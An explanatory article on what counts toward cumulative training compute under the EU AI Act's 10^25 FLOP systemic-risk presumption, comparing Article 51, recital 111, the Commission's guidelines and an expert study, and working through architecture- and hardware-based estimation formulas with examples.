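# What counts toward cumulative training compute under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

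## What is the 10^25 rule, and what follows from crossing it?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that developers build into such products. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, left them out of its first draft of the Act. The Council and the Parliament proposed adding them, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

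Chapter V sets two tiers of duties for providers. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. In the lower tier, a provider mainly has to document the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) also have safety duties. Models usually enter this upper tier through the 10^25 rule. Once more than 10^25 floating-point operations have gone into training a model, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which make a general-purpose model a systemic-risk model. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models that were on the market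 before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The legal definition in Article 3(67) is slightly wider: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP is a count, while FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed. Writers often mix the two up; Mayer Brown's law firm update *EU AI Act News* (2026), for instance, uses "FLOPS" for the count. The threshold is a total number of operations, so speed affects only how long a computing cluster takes to reach it. A cluster that performs 10^19 operations a second reaches 10^25 in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, and one a tenth as fast takes almost four months.

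Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often parts of words. In a forward pass, the computer runs the model on an input to get an output, such as a guess at the next token. In the backward pass, it uses the result to compute how each parameter should change to improve the guess. A long training run repeats both passes over trillions of tokens.

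Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training is the large first run, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data and acquires its general abilities. Post-training refines those abilities through methods that include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

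A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Pre-training a hypothetical Model X with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 84% of the threshold, so whether Model X crosses it depends on which of its developer's other computations count toward the total.

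Existing models fall on both sides of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and the research group Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is about fifty times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb gives only about 3.3 × 10^24. Many developers publish no figure, and outside estimates of their models can be very inaccurate. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the guidelines"), 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission uses the guidelines to explain how it interprets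 Chapter V.

### Article 51, step by step

The 10^25 rule applies only to general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider places it on the market. Other developers can integrate it into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The full definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, expressly covers models that learn from large amounts of data by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

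"Significant generality" can't be calculated, so the Commission added an indicative test in Section 2.1 of its guidelines. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the numerical test but falls outside the definition if it can do nothing else well. The Commission also gives the example of a chess-playing model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The same reasoning would exclude that model even at 10^26 FLOP, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models.

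Under Article 51(1), a model that meets the definition can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 51*, lists them as points (a) and (b).

Route (a) applies to models with high-impact capabilities, which should be established using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative. In its guidelines, the Commission declines to tie it to a fixed level of capability and expects it to change as models improve.

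Under route (b), the Commission decides that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the amount of training compute, benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users the model has in the Union. The panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026 and first met in person that November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

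*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using route (b) for ESM3, a protein model. It suggests that the Commission first read "generality" and "distinct tasks" broadly enough for a protein model to count as general-purpose, and then designate ESM3. The first step is necessary because the Commission cannot designate a model that falls outside Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model, however dangerous the model might be.

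Article 51(2) contains the 10^25 rule, which belongs to route (a). A general-purpose AI model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This total is the model's cumulative training compute. Compute is a practical measure because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure that providers can estimate reasonably easily. In its guidelines, the Commission gives this reason for its own 10^23 test and concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

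A finding that a model has high-impact capabilities is normally enough to put it in the systemic-risk class, and no one has to prove that the particular model is risky. This is because Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the many products that other companies build on it.

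### Why a presumption is not a verdict

The presumption in Article 51(2) shifts the burden of proof to the provider. Without it, the Commission would have to compare a model with the most advanced ones and show that it keeps up with them. Instead, the Commission can rely on the compute total until the provider produces good evidence against it. A provider may submit such evidence when it notifies the Commission of the model, but the safety duties continue to apply while the Commission considers it. An obvious candidate for rebuttal would be a model that was trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and scores far behind the leaders.

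A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be classified as having systemic risk, because neither route in Article 51(1) requires a minimum amount of compute. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models of its day would have high-impact capabilities under route (a), although no presumption would help the Commission establish them. The Commission could also designate the model under route (b).

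Strictly, capability is the legal test and compute is evidence of it, though some of the European Commission's shorter explanations blur this. Its FAQ, for example, calls route (a) the "compute threshold condition". In practice the label is close to accurate, because when the Commission published the guidelines, it had not yet specified the "technical tools and methodologies" for measuring high-impact capabilities, a task for delegated acts (binding secondary rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the Act). In the meantime, the only triggers for a notification under the guidelines are the 10^25 threshold and a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's systemic-risk model. A provider checking whether it must notify therefore has to start with its compute total.

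### What the class triggers

Article 55 adds four duties to those that all providers of general-purpose AI models have:

- Model evaluation. The provider must test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider has to document the results.
- Risk assessment and mitigation. The provider must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at Union level, including risks whose source lies in the development of the model and not only in its use.
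- Incident reporting. The provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents of this kind, for example the theft of a model's parameters.
- Cybersecurity. The provider must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

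These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which the European Commission interprets as beginning with the start of the large pre-training run. Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative in the Union. The Commission notes that these exemptions end once a model counts as a systemic-risk model. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of specific measures, or by showing that they meet the duties through other adequate means.

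The four duties apply together, not in steps as compute grows. If Model X stays at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission neither finds that it has high-impact capabilities nor designates it, its provider has none of these duties. At 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider has all four unless it can rebut the presumption. A disputed item worth 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore decide whether Model X crosses the threshold, but it would make no difference for a model like Grok 4.

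### Which texts bind

The rules on what to count come from three kinds of text, and the most detailed text has the least legal force.

The Act's articles are binding law in every member state, but they contain little about how to count compute beyond the phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Recital 111 mentions activities such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, guide the interpretation of the articles and create no obligations of their own. The EU Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions it introduces.

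Almost all the more specific guidance is in the Commission's guidelines, especially Annex A.1, which gives examples of what to include and what to leave out. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act, but they do not bind providers. The Commission acknowledges in Section 1 of the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but adds that it will base its enforcement on its own reading. A provider that counts differently does not break the law merely by doing so, but it risks a fine from the Commission and might have to go to court to find out who is right.

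The guidelines are also easier to change than the Act. Amending an article normally requires the Parliament and the Council, although Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the threshold by delegated act. The Commission can revise its guidelines alone, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* points out in arguing for a wider test for general-purpose models.

Article 51 has not changed so far and still contains the 10^25 figure. The main amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission marks no change to the article in the consolidated text of that date.

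The date on which the guidelines were formally adopted is unconfirmed. In July 2025 the Commission approved the content of a draft, a step that it often takes before translation and formal adoption. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now offers the text in all 24 official languages, but the only date it gives is the publication date, 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another. The second date appears to be an error for 18 July 2025. The April date may be that of formal adoption, but the Commission's page does not confirm it. Neither page mentions any change to the rules on counting compute, and Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 test as the July 2025 text. That text is therefore the one to work from.

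## What test decides whether a computation counts?

Article 51(2) covers computation "used for" a model's training. That phrase could mean the training runs alone, or all the computation a developer did to make the model good. One sentence in recital 111 of the Act explains the phrase. The Commission's guidelines turn that sentence into a working rule, but the rule and the recital do not always give the same result.

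### Recital 111, phrase by phrase

According to *Recital 111* of the AI Act, available on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the cumulative total includes computation used across "activities and methods" that are meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". It gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. Its wording ("includes", "such as") leaves the list open, so reinforcement learning can count even though the recital doesn't name it.

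The recital's phrase "activities and methods" is wider than "training runs". Pre-training and fine-tuning change the model's parameters, but the recital also lists synthetic data generation, which only produces material for a separate run to train on. The total therefore can't consist of parameter updates alone. The article's wording, computation "used for" training, can be read to include or exclude producing data, and the recital merely points to one of those readings. A provider might object that producing data falls outside the article and that, under *Nilsson*, a recital can't widen it, but that objection looks weak when the article's wording already allows both readings.

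The phrase "intended to enhance the capabilities" sets a test of purpose. Computation falls within it only if it is meant to improve the model, whether or not the model improves. A fine-tuning run meant to improve a model's coding therefore qualifies even if the model ends up coding worse. Purpose is hard for a regulator to check, and a single run often has more than one. For example, a developer may fine-tune a model on sample conversations both to make it more helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests.

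"Prior to deployment" excludes the computation used to run the finished model for users, however large. The phrase is less clear when a developer keeps training a model after release. The Act defines "placing on the market" but not "deployment". In Section 2.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and in Section 2.3.2 it expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle. If Model X was released with a total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, an update that took more than 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train would put it over the threshold. This fits the recital's wording if "deployment" refers to the release of each new version, though the Commission doesn't offer that explanation.

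The recital also justifies counting compute on the grounds that, when the Act entered into force, cumulative compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A sensible counting rule should therefore include the computation that helps predict what a model can do, and can ignore the rest.

### The Commission's general rule

Under Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines, providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission uses this general test because the relevant activities are too varied, and change too quickly, for a complete list. The test includes future compute because providers have to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins.

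Under the general rule, a computation counts if it contributed to the model, whereas the recital's test is what the developer was trying to achieve. The two tests usually give the same answer, because developers rarely spend large sums on training that has no effect. They differ when an attempt fails. For example, if a developer experiments with generating synthetic data to improve the model but discards the results, the guidelines let the provider leave that computation out.

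However, the annex also lists computations that "need not be included", and some of them clearly do help the model. Published synthetic data can improve a model as much as unpublished synthetic data, but only the compute used to generate the unpublished data counts. The Commission's reason is that published synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. A provider can't derive such exceptions from the general rule, so it has to check the list. The general rule applies to anything not on the list. The Commission also warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

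### Two meanings of "training compute"

The guidelines use the term "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, while for a systemic-risk model it means the cumulative amount. The cumulative meaning also applies when a provider is assessing whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class, so the provider can choose the right total before it knows the answer.

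One model can therefore have two correct compute figures. If the developer of Model X had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate unpublished training data, the narrower figure would stay at 8.4 × 10^24, while the cumulative figure would be 1.04 × 10^25. A provider that compared the narrower figure with the 10^25 threshold would wrongly conclude that it did not have to notify.

The narrower meaning applies to the 10^23 test for whether a model is general-purpose. The count is probably simpler there because many more companies have to apply that test, and the European Commission wanted conditions that are easy to check. The FAQ from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk blurs the distinction by describing the 10^23 test, too, in terms of "cumulative compute". The annex is more precise, and the discrepancy matters only for models close to 10^23 whose developers used a lot of compute on something other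 than parameter updates.

### The expert study's proposal

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their outside study ("the expert study") does not state the Commission's position. They wanted a definition that would still work when training methods changed, because a list of named techniques would need constant revision.

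Under their first rule, R1, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model counts by default. For doubtful cases, a provider answers two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to any of the questions is "yes". The second question separates material that a developer could reuse for any model, such as an ordinary dataset, from material that is useful mainly to the model that helped produce it.

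AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much the answer to the second question can change the count. According to Erben and colleagues, the search that chose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. R1 includes the search because it depended on the program's skill at that moment, and a different model would have gained much less from the resulting positions.

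The study's annex makes R1 harder to apply. It lists three features that identify computation a provider may exclude. The first is that the computation does not directly update the final model's parameters. If that feature were enough on its own, providers could exclude everything that the second question includes, such as AlphaGo Zero's search. The list only makes sense if computation must have all three features to be excluded, although the study doesn't state this explicitly.

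Another rule, R3, spares providers from tracking small items in detail. A provider could certify that all the techniques it hasn't reported separately make up less than 20% of total training compute. The 20% figure is based on measurement error. Erben and colleagues compared two standard ways of estimating compute and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two estimates therefore differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, which the study rounds up to 20%. The argument is that errors of this size hardly matter because thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten.

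That is reasonable for a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP but much less so for one near the threshold. Suppose Model X's minor items came to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. They would be 19% of its total, small enough for R3, but whether the model crosses the threshold would depend on them. The study is unclear on whether a provider could leave such items out of the total or only out of the detailed records. R3 refers to "detailed tracking", but regulators could still ask for a technique to be "explicitly counted" if they had concerns about risk, which suggests that a provider could otherwise leave it out of the total. The Commission didn't adopt anything like R3. Its guidelines allow some error in the overall estimate, but they don't exempt any activity for being small.

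### Evaluations, red-teaming and safety training

These approaches amount to three tests: a computation's purpose, its contribution to capabilities, and its role in updating parameters. Developers' safety work is useful for comparing the tests because much of it involves running or training the model for reasons other than making it more capable.

An evaluation that only measures a model fails all three. For example, a developer might run the model on a set of chemistry questions and record the score without changing the model. The European Commission accordingly lets providers leave out "purely diagnostic processes" that do not enhance capabilities, such as model evaluations and red-teaming. Red-teaming is another name for adversarial testing, which Article 55 requires for systemic-risk models. Leaving out these tests also prevents a provider just below the threshold from crossing it by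 testing its model more thoroughly.

An evaluation is hard to describe as "purely" diagnostic if its results feed directly back into training, although the guidelines don't discuss this case. In active learning, for example, software checks what a model gets wrong and automatically selects more training examples of that kind. Erben and colleagues list active learning among the processes that count under R1, because the selection depends on the model's current performance. Active learning is also meant to improve the model and contributes to its capabilities. If an engineer instead reads the scores and then changes the training plan, the provider has a better argument for leaving the evaluation out of the total, because the annex also excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans".

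Red-teaming can likewise stop being purely diagnostic. Suppose an automated attacker produces a million conversations in which the model gives dangerous advice, and the developer then uses them to train the model to refuse. The compute used to generate the conversations counts under R1, because they are training inputs that depend on the model's current weaknesses. It probably also counts under the guidelines, because the conversations are unpublished synthetic data. A provider that relied on the purpose test could still argue for excluding it, because the aim was to make the model safer, not more capable.

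The same argument has its greatest effect on safety training, meaning fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or follow rules of conduct. On a narrow reading of the recital, the purpose of safety training isn't to "enhance the capabilities" of the model. Whether it contributes to capabilities depends on the method and on how one defines a capability. But it updates the model's parameters, so it counts under R1. It also counts under the guidelines, which don't mention safety training but include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The recital's examples also support counting it, since they include fine-tuning without any exception based on its aim.

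Erben and colleagues argue against exempting safety training. They write that techniques that improve safety are often difficult to distinguish from techniques that improve capabilities, and that safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. An exemption would therefore make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent and less useful. It would also give providers a reason to describe ordinary post-training as safety work, though the study does not state that risk explicitly.

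Erben and colleagues support this with reasoning and report no experiment that isolates safety training. Their closest evidence concerns Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. After fine-tuning the model on example answers, AllenAI trained it to prefer the kind of answer that graders had rated as more useful. Its aggregate score on performance tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2, a gain that Erben and colleagues call marginal. The result shows that a method for shaping a model's behaviour can also raise its measured performance. But because the graders were rating usefulness, it is weak evidence of what happens when a model is trained to refuse.

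The best argument for exempting safety training is that a provider just under the threshold could otherwise avoid the Article 55 duties by doing less of it, which is contrary to the Act's purpose. The strength of that incentive depends on how much compute safety training uses. Tülu's preference training took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. For Model X to cross the threshold through safety training alone, its developer would have to use 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 19% of the pre-training compute. At Tülu's proportions, almost no provider would gain anything by cutting back. If post-training keeps growing, the incentive will grow too, but so will the amount of compute that providers could keep out of the total by claiming an exemption.

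Safety training also does little to get a model out of the systemic-risk class. In Section 2.3.3 of the guidelines, the European Commission rejects the argument that a model presents no systemic risk because its provider has taken, or plans to take, measures against that risk. Such measures are a way to comply with the systemic-risk duties once those duties apply.

Training that removes abilities is harder to classify. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget, for example, how to build a weapon. Unlearning is not intended to make the model more capable and doesn't have that effect, so it fails the tests of purpose and contribution, but it does update parameters. In the annex, the Commission presents parameter updates as a particular case of compute that contributes to capabilities and doesn't address updates that reduce capabilities. The safest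 reading for a provider is that compute used for unlearning counts.

Data filtering leads to the reverse result. A developer may run a small AI model over trillions of tokens of web text to remove low-quality pages before pre-training a large one. The filtering is meant to improve the large model and does contribute to its capabilities, but it updates none of that model's parameters and does not depend on its state. Erben and colleagues would exclude this kind of data preprocessing. The Commission's general rule, taken literally, would include it, though the guidelines don't mention filtering.

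### What changed between April and July 2025

The contribution test was a late addition. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working paper open for public comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025, had a narrower rule. The rule covered activities that were part of training, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training guided by people's ratings of a model's answers), and activities "directly feeding into" training, such as synthetic data generation. Both kinds of activity had to be intended to enhance the model's capabilities, as in the recital.

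The AI Office then excluded two categories. The first was activities before the large pre-training run, including research and development, prototyping, smaller test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings). The second was methods that improve a model only while it is in use. The paper's example was scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it do things like use tools or work through a task in steps.

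The first boundary, a cut-off by date, was awkward for synthetic data. Developers usually have to generate synthetic pre-training data before the run starts, so the compute used to generate it could count because the data fed into training, but also be excluded because of its date. The Commission dropped the date cut-off in the final guidelines. The guidelines still exclude most experiments, but now because experiments help only through what people learn from them.

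The final text also drops the reference to intention from the working rule, although the Commission still quotes the recital. Under the April text, a provider could have argued that its refusal training was part of training but not "intended to enhance model capabilities", even though the paper named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers often use both to teach refusals and to improve capabilities. The final text's sentence on parameter updates makes that argument much weaker.

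The list of exclusions in the final guidelines was mostly new. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists the examples of excluded activities among the main changes to the rules on estimating compute. The new list names evaluations and red-teaming for the first time. The April paper had mentioned testing only among the activities before the large pre-training run. The Commission also revised the treatment of synthetic data and of models built from other models. The final guidelines no longer mention scaffolding, so they no longer confirm that it is excluded, but it almost certainly still is, since it is not training.

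The two definitions of training compute are another addition. In their expert study, Erben and colleagues define *cumulative* compute as the total computation directly contributing to parameter updates in the final model. The Commission uses nearly the same words for its narrower definition, which covers ordinary general-purpose models, and gives "cumulative" a wider meaning. It acknowledges drawing on the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, whose work includes the study, but doesn't explain why it kept the narrower definition out of the systemic-risk test. The likely reason is the recital, because Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out reusable synthetic data but concede that the recital supports counting it.

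### What the guidelines include, exclude and leave unsaid

| Computation | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that updates the model's parameters | Counts |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data that the model trains on | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the final model | Counts |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count |
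| Purely diagnostic evaluations and red-teaming | Need not count |
| Research and experiments that help only through lessons learnt by humans | Need not count |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Need not count |
| Recomputing intermediate results (activations) to save memory | Need not count |
| Safety training | Not named; counts as parameter updates |
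| Unlearning | Not named; probably counts as parameter updates |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Not named; the general rule points to counting them |
| Evaluations that automatically select training data | Not named; the general rule points to counting them |
| Filtering training data with an AI model | Not named; the general rule points to counting it |
| Scaffolding and other computation while the model is in use | Not named; almost certainly outside the total |

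## How do providers work out the number?

In Annex A.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission lets providers estimate training compute with any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The annex describes two common methods. The architecture-based approach calculates compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, and the hardware-based approach calculates it from the chips, their speed and their running time. Providers should document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainties.

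### Counting from the model

One forward pass and one backward pass make a full pass, and the total is the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in each. For "some dense large language models", the Commission shortens this to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

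The 6 comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes four, two to compute how the error depends on the parameter and two to compute how it depends on the layer's input, which is needed to correct earlier layers.

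Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the compute needed to train on the same token. Researchers routinely use this figure. For example, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports 2.18 × 10^20 FLOP for running a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.56 billion tokens, or 2.0 FLOP per parameter per token. For Model X, generating a token would take about 4 × 10^11 FLOP and training on one about 1.2 × 10^12.

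One of the Commission's examples in Annex A.3 is Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Model X's 8.4 × 10^24 comes from the same formula. The token count, D, includes repeats, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens for Model G, another of its examples, which went through 61 billion tokens 164 times.

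The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text. That part grows with the length of the text, so the Commission limits the formula to "large" models, which a footnote defines as having significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. Read literally, this condition excludes almost nothing, because the threshold for a context of 131,000 tokens is only about 11,000 parameters. The footnote appears to contain a mistake, because it cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who instead compare the context length with the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Widths are typically in the thousands, so models with long contexts can fail that version of the test.

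The omission usually makes little difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. They recommend a more detailed formula for models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

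### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, or of other chips.
- L is the time they run, in seconds.
- H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

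The Commission uses this method for Model B, an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips. GPU-hours already combine N and L, so the calculation is 200,000 × 3,600 seconds × (3 × 10^14) × 50%, or about 10^23 FLOP. Model X's pre-training would take 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips 30 days, assuming a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to get right. Erben and colleagues say it usually ranges from 20% to 60% for language models, because parts of a chip often sit idle until data or earlier results arrive. If the provider of Model X assumed 40% and the real figure was 48%, the true total would be just over 10^25.

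A utilisation figure also means little unless the reader knows which peak speed it was measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. That is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak of 989 trillion, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook lists as achievable. A provider that multiplied the 70% by Nvidia's peak would overstate its compute by about a quarter. Stated peaks can be wrong in either direction. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with cheaper chips, reports that one type of GPU reached only three quarters of its advertised speed on a large matrix multiplication, while another reached 108%. The Commission asks for the theoretical peak, so a provider should calculate U against that figure even when the chip can't reach it.

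The formula uses the average utilisation for the whole duration of the run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for pre-training once it was running steadily, but an average of 18% over all the steps, because training was slower after restarts. Using 21% would overstate that run's compute by about a sixth.

The Commission doesn't define "GPU utilisation". Monitoring software often uses the term for the share of time a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100% even when the chip performs far fewer operations than it could. The suitable measure is model FLOP utilisation, which compares the operations that training the model requires with the chips' theoretical peak.

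### Both methods on the same model

In its April 2025 consultation paper, the AI Office estimated one language model's training compute with both formulas. The model has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based formula gives 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developers reported 3,456 A100 GPU-hours for every 300 billion tokens, or about 35,000 in all. With the A100's peak speed and the reported utilisation of 56%, the hardware-based formula gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 7% more.

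The gap is larger for Llama 3.1 405B. The architecture-based formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of pre-training. At 41%, the hardware-based result is about 4.5 × 10^25, or 19% higher. The GPU-hours probably include interruptions or work outside pre-training, while the utilisation figures describe the speed of the run itself.

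Agreement between the methods is limited evidence that the estimate is correct, because both usually rely on the same approximation. Developers usually calculate model FLOP utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by about 6 FLOP for each parameter, then dividing by the peak speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware-based formula gives 6 × P × D again. Comparing the methods can still reveal errors in the running time or the token count, but checking the factor of 6 independently would require operation counts from the chips themselves.

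The Commission's Model H shows the risk of assuming a utilisation figure. Training this one-billion-parameter language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which the Commission converted to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. Under the other formula, that much compute would imply about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as in any of the Commission's other examples. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Llama-3.2-1B, which is about the same size, with 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission doesn't identify the model behind its example, but if Model H was trained on a similar amount of data, its utilisation was closer to 4% and the published estimate is about twelve times too high.

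### Precision, recomputation and inactive parameters

Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats, typically performing twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can halve the training time but leaves the total unchanged. Erben and colleagues support equal counting on the grounds that, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only slightly better than one trained in 16-bit.

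In the hardware-based formula, H still has to match the precision format. Under the AI Office's draft, providers would have used a weighted average when the same type of chip used several formats, but the final text mentions averaging only across types of chip. If the format changes during training, a provider can calculate each period separately, but that doesn't help when one chip runs several formats at once. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the shortest format, which may overestimate the total.

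They also suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for models with one-bit parameters, which replace most multiplications with simpler operations. This figure is doubtful as a count of operations, because they derive it from energy savings. The Act's definition covers only operations involving floating-point numbers, and the guidelines don't explain how to treat training that relies heavily on whole-number arithmetic.

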